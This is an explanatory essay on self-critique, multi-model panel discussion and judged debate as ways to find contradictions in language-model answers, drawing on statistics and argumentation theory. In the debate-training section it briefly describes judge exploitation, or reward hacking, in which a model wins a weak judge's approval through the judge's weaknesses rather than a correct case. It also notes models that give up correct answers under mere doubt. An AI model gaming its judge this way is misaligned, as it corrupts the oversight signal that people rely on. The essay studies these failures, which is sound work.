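# Debate and self-critique as ways to find contradictions in AI model outputs

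## Three ways to make models check answers

Large language models make mistakes, some of which show up as contradictions, meaning statements that cannot all be true. Researchers and developers try to find such mistakes by having models check their own or one another's answers, and most use one of three procedures. In self-critique, a model examines its own answer and may revise it. In panel discussion, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and usually vote. In judged debate, models argue for and against an answer, and a separate judge, often a person or a weaker model, decides.

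One reason to check a language model's answers is that the same question can produce different ones. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Developers can remove this randomness by having the software always pick the most probable token, but the answers of commercial services still vary, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests changes from moment to moment. The grouping affects the order in which the chips add rounded numbers, which can change the answer.

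A model can give opposite answers to the same question. In an experiment described in Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked free versions of ChatGPT (ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024, ChatGPT-5 mini in 2025) whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. They asked about each hypothesis ten times in identical words. For several hypotheses, ChatGPT answered true five times and false five times. Stronger models also vary, at least on open-ended questions. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and asked for the main complaints and requests. Between any two runs, on average, roughly three quarters of the categories in one list had no counterpart in the other. Test scores hide much of this variation, because a score averaged over hundreds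 of questions can stay stable while individual answers change. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that when each of the Arabic-centred Jais 3 models was run three times on every benchmark, almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point.

A reader who gets only one answer has little evidence of whether it is right, since a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written report on China's nine social strata. The report assigns 1% of households to the second stratum, 10% to the third, 45% to the fourth and about 25% to the lowest four together. It then puts some 80 million households in the fifth, which by its own figures is another quarter of the country. These shares total more than 100% even without the richest stratum. No single figure looks odd, so a reader has to add them up to find the error.

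Many readers do not stop to check an answer. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) classes the result as an "invisible failure", in which the output is wrong or inadequate, the user does not react, and the conversation looks like a success.

Judged debate is the oldest of the three procedures. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), because people can train a system by rating its answers only as long as they can tell good answers from bad. In their proposal, two systems compete, each exposing the other's flaws to a human judge. The language models of the time could not debate this way, so the first trial used pictures of handwritten digits, with single pixels in place of arguments. Saunders, Yeh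 and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained language models to write critiques in prose in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), chiefly to help people find flaws in summaries. Du, Li and colleagues at MIT and Google Brain had a different motive for panel discussion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), they wanted to get more accurate answers from existing models. Much of the literature still uses their name, "multi-agent debate", for a procedure that has no judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explicitly separate it from judged debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

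### One faulty answer, three procedures

Suppose a resident asks a model what the town spends on its libraries. The answer's first paragraph gives a total of $4.2 million a year. Its third paragraph lists $2.6 million for staff, $0.9 million for buildings and $0.4 million for books as the full breakdown, but these add up to $3.9 million. The resident doesn't know about this mismatch, or that the total matches the town's accounts and the list omits $0.3 million for e-book licences.

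Self-critique needs only the model that wrote the answer. A program gives the model the question and its answer and asks for flaws, then adds the critique and asks for a new version. A useful critique of the library answer would state that the three items add up to $3.9 million, not $4.2 million. Saunders and colleagues trained some of their models on objections this specific. In one exercise, the task is to add 505,579 and 900,050, and the critique has to name a wrong digit in the answer and give its correct value. Unless the developer adds a search tool or a document, the only new text the model sees is its own. The model also decides the final answer, and may correct the total, change an item, or return the answer unchanged. A developer can leave that decision to a person instead, as Saunders and colleagues did when they showed the critiques to human evaluators.

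In a panel discussion, each participant first answers separately. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of one ChatGPT model from early 2023 and two rounds of discussion. The copies were identical, but sampling gave them different answers. After the first answers, the software pastes the other participants' responses into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. It can repeat this for as many rounds as the developer will pay for. In the library case, the first copy might produce the faulty answer above, a second might give $4.2 million with all four items, and a third $3.9 million with three. After reading the others, the first copy could add the missing item, or it could instead abandon its total and adopt the third copy's. All participants see all the answers and any reasoning they include, and none has more authority than another. If the answers still differ at the end,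 the usual rule is to take the most common one.

In judged debate, a judge outside the group makes the decision. Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's. In the library example, the first debater defends $4.2 million, and the opponent claims $3.9 million and points to the sum of the listed items. The first debater replies that the list left out the e-book licences and cites the line in the accounts. The opponent then has to show that this line does not exist or does not belong in the total. If the exchange goes well, the judge can decide by checking that one line instead of the whole budget.

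The judge may know far less than the debaters. In the reading experiments described in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. Versions of the game also differ in how much freedom they give the critic, the model that assesses or attacks the answer. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tried instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions and object only to flaws that matter, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare judged debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer before the judge without an opponent.

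### At answering time and in training

All three procedures can run at answering time, between the user's question and the answer. The check then affects only that answer, not the model itself. Commercial products already work this way. In the Critique mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent, a GPT model drafts a report and a Claude model reviews it for accuracy, completeness and sound citations before the user gets it, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*. The agent's Model Council mode runs the same question through GPT and Claude side by side. The user gets both full reports, with a summary of where they agree and diverge, and chooses between them. This falls short of a panel discussion because neither model revises its report after reading the other's.

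The other use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output gets a numerical score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable. The reward can come directly from ground truth when it exists. Ground truth is the correct answer as established independently of the model and the judge, for instance by an answer key or, for a computer program, by running tests. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy, for which there is no answer key, and the people who would have to grade it may not understand it well enough. In such cases the verdict of a judged debate can serve as the reward.

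Kenton and colleagues train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, well behind the strongest models of late 2026, to play both parts. It first solves a mathematics problem and then criticises the solution. It reasons separately in each part, and neither the opponent nor the judge can read that reasoning. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which reads the problem, the solution and the critique and votes eight times on whether the solution should win. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes for the solution, and the critic's is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight would give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The training algorithm updates the model from its outputs in both parts, while the judge never changes.

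This kind of reward is only as reliable as the judge's verdict. A model can also get it through judge exploitation, which means winning approval through the judge's weaknesses rather than a correct case. Researchers therefore test the method on problems with known answers. Kenton and colleagues kept the answers out of the debate training and used them to measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. Elasky and colleagues did no training. They had judges label answers to programming problems and logic puzzles as correct or incorrect, then compared the labels with ground truth to see whether debate would provide better rewards than consultancy.

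Irving and colleagues noted that, after training, the procedure can stop as soon as the debaters have stated their answers, without a debate. The resident who asked about the libraries would then see an ordinary reply, with no critic or judge involved, and any improvement would come from the changes training made to the model's parameters.

### What a corrected answer leaves open

Suppose one of these procedures has made the total in the library answer match its items. This could have happened in at least two ways. The model may have lowered the total to $3.9 million only because the two figures clashed, which makes the answer consistent but wrong. This is consistency filtering, which removes or changes answers because they conflict with others, without weighing the reasons for them. Or an objection that the items fell short of the total may have led to the discovery that the e-book licences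 were missing. That would be reasoned disagreement, in which specific objections are answered and the quality of the reasons decides the outcome.

Du and colleagues wrote that when copies of a model have to reach a consensus, facts on which the copies differ may be either removed or corrected. In their worked example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy counted 225 gems and the other 595, the correct total. In the second round, the first copy compared the two solutions and corrected its count of rubies, but wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and got 560. In the third round, it answered 595 and said it agreed with the other copy, without naming any mistake in the 560. The exchange doesn't show whether the first copy reached its final answer through reasoning or changed it merely because it saw a different one.

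How far anyone should trust the output depends partly on whether self-critique, panel discussion and judged debate produce reasoned disagreement or only filter for consistency. Microsoft presents the comparison in Model Council as a way to choose between reports "with higher confidence", and people will tend to take agreement as a reason for confidence whether or not good reasons produced it. In the resident's case, anyone who did the sum could at least see from the gap between $4.2 million and $3.9 million that something was wrong. If the procedure merely lowers the total, the answer is off by $0.3 million and the gap that revealed the problem is gone.

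## What a contradiction proves and what agreement does not

A reader who notices that the items in the library answer don't add up to the total can be sure the answer contains a mistake without checking the town's accounts. But the arithmetic doesn't show which of five claims is wrong: the total, the three amounts, or the claim that the three items are the full breakdown. At least one must be false, and an error in any of them could explain the gap. In this case the list is incomplete, which is the error a reader is least likely to suspect.

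Consistency does not prove that an answer is correct. If the model had written $5 million in total, with $3 million for staff, $1.5 million for buildings and $0.5 million for books, the figures would add up but all be wrong. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) imagine a perfectly consistent model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre. A model can also become less consistent as it becomes more accurate. When they trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, on correct dates and coordinates, it got more facts right on all five of their datasets, but its answers to comparison questions became less consistent on all five.

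### Where contradictions turn up

Some contradictions occur within one answer, like the library sums or the overlapping social strata in the report on China. Any reader can find them by comparing the statements. A contradiction between samples appears only when someone asks the same question again, as Cicek and colleagues did with ChatGPT. A user who asks once sees only one of the conflicting answers, and that answer may be correct.

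Contradictions can also arise between answers to logically related questions. A model's answers might put A's birth before B's, B's before C's, and C's before A's, though each answer looks fine alone. Lin and colleagues looked for such loops by asking 12 models to compare every pair in sets of artworks, historical figures and places. They then built the best single ordering they could from each model's answers and counted the comparisons that contradicted it. On 20 artworks, about 4% of the comparisons by GPT-4o (2024) and about 15% of those by o4-mini (April 2025) contradicted the ordering.

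Finally, an answer can contradict its source. If the model gives $3.9 million and the accounts give $4.2 million, a reader who trusts the accounts knows which figure to reject. Of the four cases, only this one compares the answer with information from outside the model. The comparison helps only as far as the source is reliable, and a budget document can be out of date.

Noticing a contradiction and avoiding one seem to be different abilities. Lin and colleagues also gave models lists of relative positions on an invented map that could not all be true, and told them to flag any inconsistency instead of working out a position anyway. GPT-4o flagged 15% of the 380 cases, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%. Every list contained a contradiction, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would flag a consistent list. Still, o4-mini was far better than GPT-4o at spotting contradictions in the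 lists, but worse at keeping its own answers about artworks consistent. This is probably because the model made each comparison in a separate prompt, so its conflicting answers never appeared together.

### The preface paradox

A good answer may still contain a contradiction, as a case in the philosopher David Makinson's *The Paradox of the Preface* (1965) suggests. An author has checked every statement in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, as earlier books did. The statements and the admission cannot all be true. Yet dropping the admission would be arrogant, and dropping any particular statement would mean withdrawing something the author has good evidence for.

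Suppose a book makes 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true independently of the others. The chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author should be 99% sure of each claim and about 95% sure that at least one is wrong. The same reasoning applies to a long AI-written report with a note that some of it may be mistaken. Deleting the note would make the report consistent, but it would also make it more misleading.

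Philosophers disagree about what to give up. In *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), David Christensen gives up the demand that a rational person's beliefs all be consistent. On his view, logic governs degrees of confidence, which have to obey the laws of probability, and the preface writer's degrees of confidence do obey them. Hannes Leitgeb's *A Way Out of the Preface Paradox?* (2014) keeps the demand for consistency and reinterprets the book. Leitgeb suggests that someone who publishes 300 statements commits only to the vast majority of them being true, which is compatible with the preface. This preserves consistency but gives less assurance to readers, who usually want to rely on one particular sentence rather than on most of the book being true.

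Neither reply excuses the library answer, because the number of claims in conflict matters. If k statements cannot all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, so they average at least 1/k. For the 300 claims and the preface, that average can be as low as a third of a percent, so all of them can be well supported. For the five library claims it is at least 20%, and for two statements that contradict each other it is at least 50%. A contradiction is therefore a good reason to doubt the claims involved only when there are few of them.

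### How contradiction detectors work

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built an early detector for contradictions between samples. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. The detector reduces this sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, removes the object, and prompts the model to fill the gap. ChatGPT then gave 1960. A second prompt instructs a model to explain whether the two sentences conflict and then answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, a third prompt requests a version of the original sentence without the conflicting information. After several passes, the detector deletes any sentence that still conflicts.

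With a ChatGPT model from March 2023, the method found contradictions for 17.7% of the sentences in encyclopedia-style descriptions. About 84% of the contradictions the detector reported were real, and it found 83% of all the real ones. Detection used about 79 times as many tokens as writing the text. When the researchers checked the facts themselves, both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions. In one case, both sentences gave the wrong birth year for Freeman, who was born in 1957.

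The revised sentence about Freeman said only that he was born in the United States, which is sensible when both dates are wrong. The same procedure did worse on the PlayStation 4. ChatGPT had first called it the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then, correctly, the fourth. The revision dropped both statements and kept the release year. Mündler and colleagues are right that deleting a conflict removes at least one falsehood, but here it also removed the true statement the reader needed, which the method had no way to identify.

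Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. The software samples several answers and groups those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then computes the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give 0 bits, an even split between two meanings gives 1 bit, and ten different meanings give 3.3 bits. A high value suggests that the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in *Nature* in 2024 and intended it to detect arbitrary errors that change from sample to sample. If a model learned a misconception in training and repeats it every time, the entropy is zero.

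Asking a logically linked question can sometimes expose an error that repeating the original question would not. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where nobody can look up the right answer, since checking for consistency requires only the rule that connects the questions. For example, a chess program should give the same evaluation to a position and its mirror image when mirroring doesn't affect play. Similarly, a forecaster's probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%.

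*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures such violations by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 60% chance of winning an election and the Republicans 60% as well. By those estimates, a bet that pays $1 if the Democrats win is worth 60 cents, and so is the same bet on the Republicans. A trader could sell the model both bets for $1.20 and would owe at most $1, whoever won. In the paper's tests, forecasters whose predictions were less exploitable tended to be more accurate. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, even though its answers would contain no information about the events.

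### What two matching answers are worth

When a detector finds no contradiction between a model's answers, their agreement can be evidence that they are right. For example, suppose a model is right 70% of the time and otherwise gives one of five wrong answers, each with a 6% chance. If someone asks it the same question twice and the samples are independent, both answers are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and both are the same wrong answer in 5 × 0.06² = 1.8%. The answers therefore agree in 50.8% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 49/50.8 of the time, or about 96.5%.

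Now suppose that the second sample sometimes copies the first and is independent otherwise.

| How often the second sample copies | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Chance that matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 49% | 1.8% | 96.5% |
| Half the time | 59.5% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Always | 70% | 30% | 70% |

With constant copying, the second sample adds nothing. Someone who sees only the two matching answers cannot tell which row applies.

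Disagreement remains informative even when one sample may copy the other. When two independent samples differ, at least one is wrong, and there is an 85% chance that the other is right. Copying makes disagreements rarer but leaves these odds unchanged, because the samples can differ only when the second has not copied the first. A contradiction is little help in finding the error, though, because each answer has only a 43% chance of being right.

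The hope that more votes bring more certainty goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, with its accuracy approaching 100%. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% in a group of nine. If each voter is more likely wrong than right, the same mathematics implies that the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

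C. I. Lewis made a related point about witnesses in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). When several unreliable people independently tell the same detailed story, it is probably true, because there are many ways to get a story wrong and they are unlikely to all choose the same one. If two such witnesses are each right 30% of the time, and there are seventy equally likely false stories, then a story they agree on is true about 93% of the time.

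According to Erik Olsson's *Against Coherence* (2005), this argument works only if the witnesses are independent and each report carries some weight by itself. If the model in the example merely guessed among its six possible answers, two matching guesses would be right one time in six, the same as a single guess. Even when both conditions hold, no measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that the better-fitting set is more probable, other things being equal. Olsson proved a version of this result, as did Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). In Bovens and Hartmann's proof, which of two sets is more probable can depend on how reliable the witnesses are. A coherence score for a model's answers therefore can't replace knowing how reliable each answer is and how much the answers depend on each other.

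### Errors that one model repeats

Two samples from the same model are dependent because they come from the same parameters, even though neither copies the other. An accuracy of 70% is an average over many questions, and the model may be almost always right on some and almost always wrong in the same way on others. In the extreme case, it always answers 70% of the questions correctly and gives the same wrong answer every time to each of the rest. Its samples then always agree, so their agreement is as little evidence that an answer is correct as it is in the bottom row of the table.

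GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly to hard science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which graduate students drew 50 answers per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family, released in 2025, using four-option questions from the graduate-level test GPQA Diamond. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Agreement still correlated with correctness to some degree for every model and prompt that Ding examined. Among the high-agreement answers of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, 28% were wrong when the students asked it to reason step by step, compared with 39% without such reasoning.

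Part of this agreement was on the answer letters rather than the scientific content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and asked them again. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content across the different orders for only 56% of the questions. A model that answers "C" fifty times may be doing so partly because of that option's position in the list.

A much smaller model produced similar results. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) drew 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each question on a broad multiple-choice test, split them into 16 groups of eight, and took a vote within each group. On about 3,900 of the 12,032 questions, the same option won in at least 12 groups. Their accuracy figures imply that this option was correct only about two thirds of the time.

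On easy questions, by contrast, the strongest current models tend to err only some of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and variants. The best reached 92.4%, a score that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

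Repetition alone accounts for a good part of that drop, since a model that erred at random on 3% of tries would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. All five models could solve every family within four tries. Asking again would therefore often expose such a mistake, but it would not expose GPT-4.1's fixed wrong answers on GPQA. The test requires answers to be correct every time, not just consistent, so a model that gave the same wrong count on every try would score zero.

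### Errors that different models share

When a model repeats its own mistakes, a second model can expose them only if it doesn't make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' errors are, using answers from more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

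In a small comparison on 46 GPQA questions, Ding found that models from different companies also gave some of the same wrong answers. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them. GPT-4.1 and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 both missed 12 and gave the same wrong answer to 6, too few to rule out chance.

When models agree on an answer marked wrong, the test is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 problems, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample answered incorrectly. All 37 chose the same option on one problem, and 36 did on six more. In six of these seven cases, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

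 In those cases the models were right together, and a study that trusted the key would have counted them as sharing an error.

Current models still share blind spots. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added all missed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in all three runs. Counting objects was especially hard. The models may have given different wrong answers to some of these questions. Comparing those answers would have shown that some were wrong, but it could not have supplied the right answer, because no model had given it.

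How often two models accept the same falsehood depends on how often each errs and how far their errors coincide. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, put this into a formula. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

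Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would both accept 1% of them if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, they would both accept 3.25%, more than three times as many.

In the two-sample example, the chance of copying equals this correlation, so we can substitute a measured value. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that value, matching answers in the example would be right about 82% of the time instead of 96.5%.

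Kohli's nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts n votes with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and at the same correlation even an unlimited number of models would equal only about 2.6. The majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was a useful sign, but much less reliable than the 99.99% expected from independent judges. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, who often disagreed, and some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

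Choosing models from different families does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of open-weight models, using simple classifiers that labelled claims true or false based on each model's internal activations. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, that share was higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as whether they came from the same family.

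Linked questions can reveal some of these shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues presented claims in opposing pairs, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they share a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their verdicts look the same as agreement on the truth. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written verdicts were false, but contradictions alone could establish only that 2% to 11% were. Training models to answer such pairs consistently weakens this check, because they then rarely contradict themselves and the check misses nearly all their remaining errors.

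## Reasoned disagreement defined and told apart from consistency filtering

Whether self-critique, panel discussion or judged debate does more than make answers consistent depends on what decides its outcome.

A consistency filter is a procedure whose outcome depends only on which answers conflict and how many participants or samples give each one. The reasons behind the answers make no difference. If a stands for the answers, r for the reasons that come with them and f for the procedure, then

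f(a, r) = f(a, r′)

for any other reasons r′, however bad. Majority vote is the plainest example. Someone could replace every participant's argument with a soup recipe, and as long as the answers stayed the same, the same one would win. The contradiction detector of Mündler and colleagues is a consistency filter too, because it checks whether two statements conflict but never examines the grounds for either.

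The equation also holds for a vote that gives more weight to models with better test scores. Such a vote ignores the reasons too, but it is more than a consistency filter because it uses outside evidence about which models are reliable.

Filtering can work well, as it did with the two wrong birth dates for William T. Freeman. But if two of three copies leave the e-book licences out of the library budget, a vote discards the one answer that includes them, no matter how good the reasons given for including them.

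### Five conditions

Reasoned disagreement is an exchange that meets five conditions:

1. The participants hold conflicting positions before the exchange. For example, one copy has answered $4.2 million and another $3.9 million. Doubting an answer without offering another also counts as a position.
2. Someone objects to a specific claim or step. "I got a different total" is too vague, but "your list leaves out the e-book licences" is specific.
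3. The reply addresses that objection. It may rebut the objection, concede it or repair the answer. Repeating the total is not enough.
4. The outcome depends on the reasons. It would have been different if someone had removed them or replaced them with bad ones.
5. Concessions bind the speaker later. A copy that admits the licences belong in the list cannot leave them out two turns later unless it openly withdraws the admission.

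Dependence on reasons is the hardest of these to establish, because a transcript can contain many objections and replies that had no influence on the result. Language models also answer partly at random, so the condition for them is that reasons change the probability of an answer. Suppose a copy switches from $3.9 million to $4.2 million in 70% of runs after reading about the missing licences, and in 65% of runs after reading an equally fluent objection about opening hours. The content of the good objection then accounts for only five percentage points of the switching. Experiments that remove or replace reasons measure this difference.

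A good answer doesn't have to change every time a supporting reason is withdrawn. If the accounts and a supplier's invoice both confirm the licences, the total should stay the same when either document is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) found that language models tend to change their answers after a supporting reason is withdrawn, even when the remaining reasons still justify them. Such a model reacts to the withdrawal itself rather than to what the remaining reasons support, yet it would seem to pass a crude test of whether its answers depend on reasons. A fair test therefore needs some cases where the answer should change and some where it should stay the same.

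### Commitment stores, types of dialogue and rules of discussion

Most of these conditions come from theories of how people argue. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin described dialogues as games with rules. Each speaker has a "commitment store", a running list of what they have stated or conceded. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, some rules set what a speaker may say at each point, and others set how each move changes the stores. In one of these games, a speaker asked "Why S?" must give a reason for S or withdraw it. If a speaker's store contains both S and its opposite, the other speaker can demand "Resolve S", and the first speaker must withdraw one of the two statements.

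In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) illustrates the demand with a speaker who claims never to answer questions. The speaker then confirms that this claim was an answer to a question, and has to retreat to "Well, sometimes."

By itself, "Resolve S" is a consistency filter for a single speaker, because it requires the speaker to drop one statement but doesn't determine which. Lowering the library total to $3.9 million would satisfy it. The accounts and the missing licences enter the exchange only when a participant demands reasons. Like consistency, reasoned disagreement doesn't guarantee truth. Hamblin judged arguments by whether the participants accept the premises, not by whether the premises are true, so two copies that both state the accounts incorrectly could follow every rule and still agree on a false total.

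In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe described in more detail how commitments bind a speaker. Krabbe explains that a speaker who asserts something has to defend it on request, whereas a speaker who merely concedes it only allows the other side to use it as a premise. Speakers may withdraw either kind of statement in many circumstances, but this has consequences. In one of Krabbe's dialogues, Peter claims that the fine skating weather will hold because the almanac predicts it. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter gives it up and loses the argument that relied on it. He keeps his claim about the weather but has to find new support, so he turns to the weather reports. Similarly, a speaker who accepts every premise of an argument has to accept the conclusion or take back a premise.

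Krabbe also describes a much shorter conversation, in which Peter says the weather will hold, Olga asks why, and Peter replies, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a successful discussion because it ends the dispute, and a speaker can give in without hearing an argument. It is not reasoned disagreement under the five conditions, since neither speaker has given a reason. A model that abandons its answer as soon as a user asks "Are you sure?" behaves like Peter.

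Walton and Krabbe sort dialogues by purpose into persuasion, inquiry, negotiation, deliberation, information-seeking and quarrels. Walton (1993) writes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that each side in a persuasion dialogue tries to prove a claim. In negotiation, a commitment is a sacrifice that one side makes in the hope of a similar sacrifice from the other. Walton traces several fallacies to shifts from one type of dialogue to another, and a panel of models instructed to reach a consensus risks such a shift. If two copies start at $3.9 million and $4.2 million and settle on $4.05 million, they have negotiated. That compromise would be sensible for a price, but no line in the accounts supports the figure.

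Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up ten rules for a "critical discussion", in which people try to resolve a difference of opinion by argument. ICAR's *Rules* reproduces the list from their 2004 book. People who advance a view must defend it when asked, and critics may attack only views that the other side has put forward. Neither side may falsely deny a starting point that both have accepted. The rule on conclusions comes closest to requiring that the outcome depend on reasons. Under this rule, defenders must give up a view if their defence of it fails, and critics must give up their doubt if the defence is conclusive.

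A text can contain many arguments without being part of such a discussion. In *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT in April 2025 how a child could convince its parents to buy a new smartphone. ChatGPT gave arguments for the phone but no counterarguments, and it didn't ask why the child wanted a new phone. They present this as an illustration, not as a finding about all models.

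The rules of critical discussion apply to what people say, so a reader can check a transcript against most of them. But the reader can only tell whether the reasons made a difference by comparing the exchange with others in which the reasons were missing or bad. This comparison matters more for models than for people, because a model can produce a well-formed objection and reply whether or not either affects its final answer.

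### Acceptable arguments

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to calculate which arguments survive an exchange. In *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995), Dung ignores what arguments say and keeps only a list of which argument attacks which. The library case needs three:

- A: The breakdown leaves out $0.3 million for e-book licences.
- B: The total must be wrong, because the breakdown adds up to only $3.9 million.
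- C: The town spends $4.2 million, because the answer gives that total.

Suppose argument A attacks argument B, and B attacks argument C. We accept A because nothing attacks it. A therefore defeats B, and since B was the only argument attacking C, C becomes acceptable again. The acceptable set is {A, C}.

In Dung's terms, a set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends. The calculation starts from the empty set and applies F until nothing changes: F(∅) = {A}, F({A}) = {A, C}, F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The result is the "grounded extension", the most cautious of several solutions that Dung defined.

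This requires more than consistency. The set {B} is also free of internal conflict, but it has no defence against A. The number of supporters doesn't matter either. If a hundred participants repeated B, A would still defeat every copy, whereas a majority vote would produce $3.9 million.

Still, the calculation uses only the list of attacks, so three other arguments with the same attacks would give the same result. In that respect it resembles a filter. Whether the whole procedure involves reasoning depends on how an assessor identifies the attacks. If A had said instead that the libraries are popular, a competent assessor would see that this doesn't undermine B and would record no attack. B would then stand unopposed, and C would fall. The assessor's judgment therefore makes the outcome depend on the reasons given.

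Suppose a program records an attack whenever two arguments lead to conflicting answers. Conflict is mutual, so every attack runs in both directions. If A and B attack each other, and so do B and C, then every argument is attacked and the grounded extension is empty. {A, C} and {B} can each defend themselves, and the list of attacks gives no reason to prefer either. Used this way, Dung's method is a consistency filter that reports a conflict but cannot resolve it.

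### Hard cases

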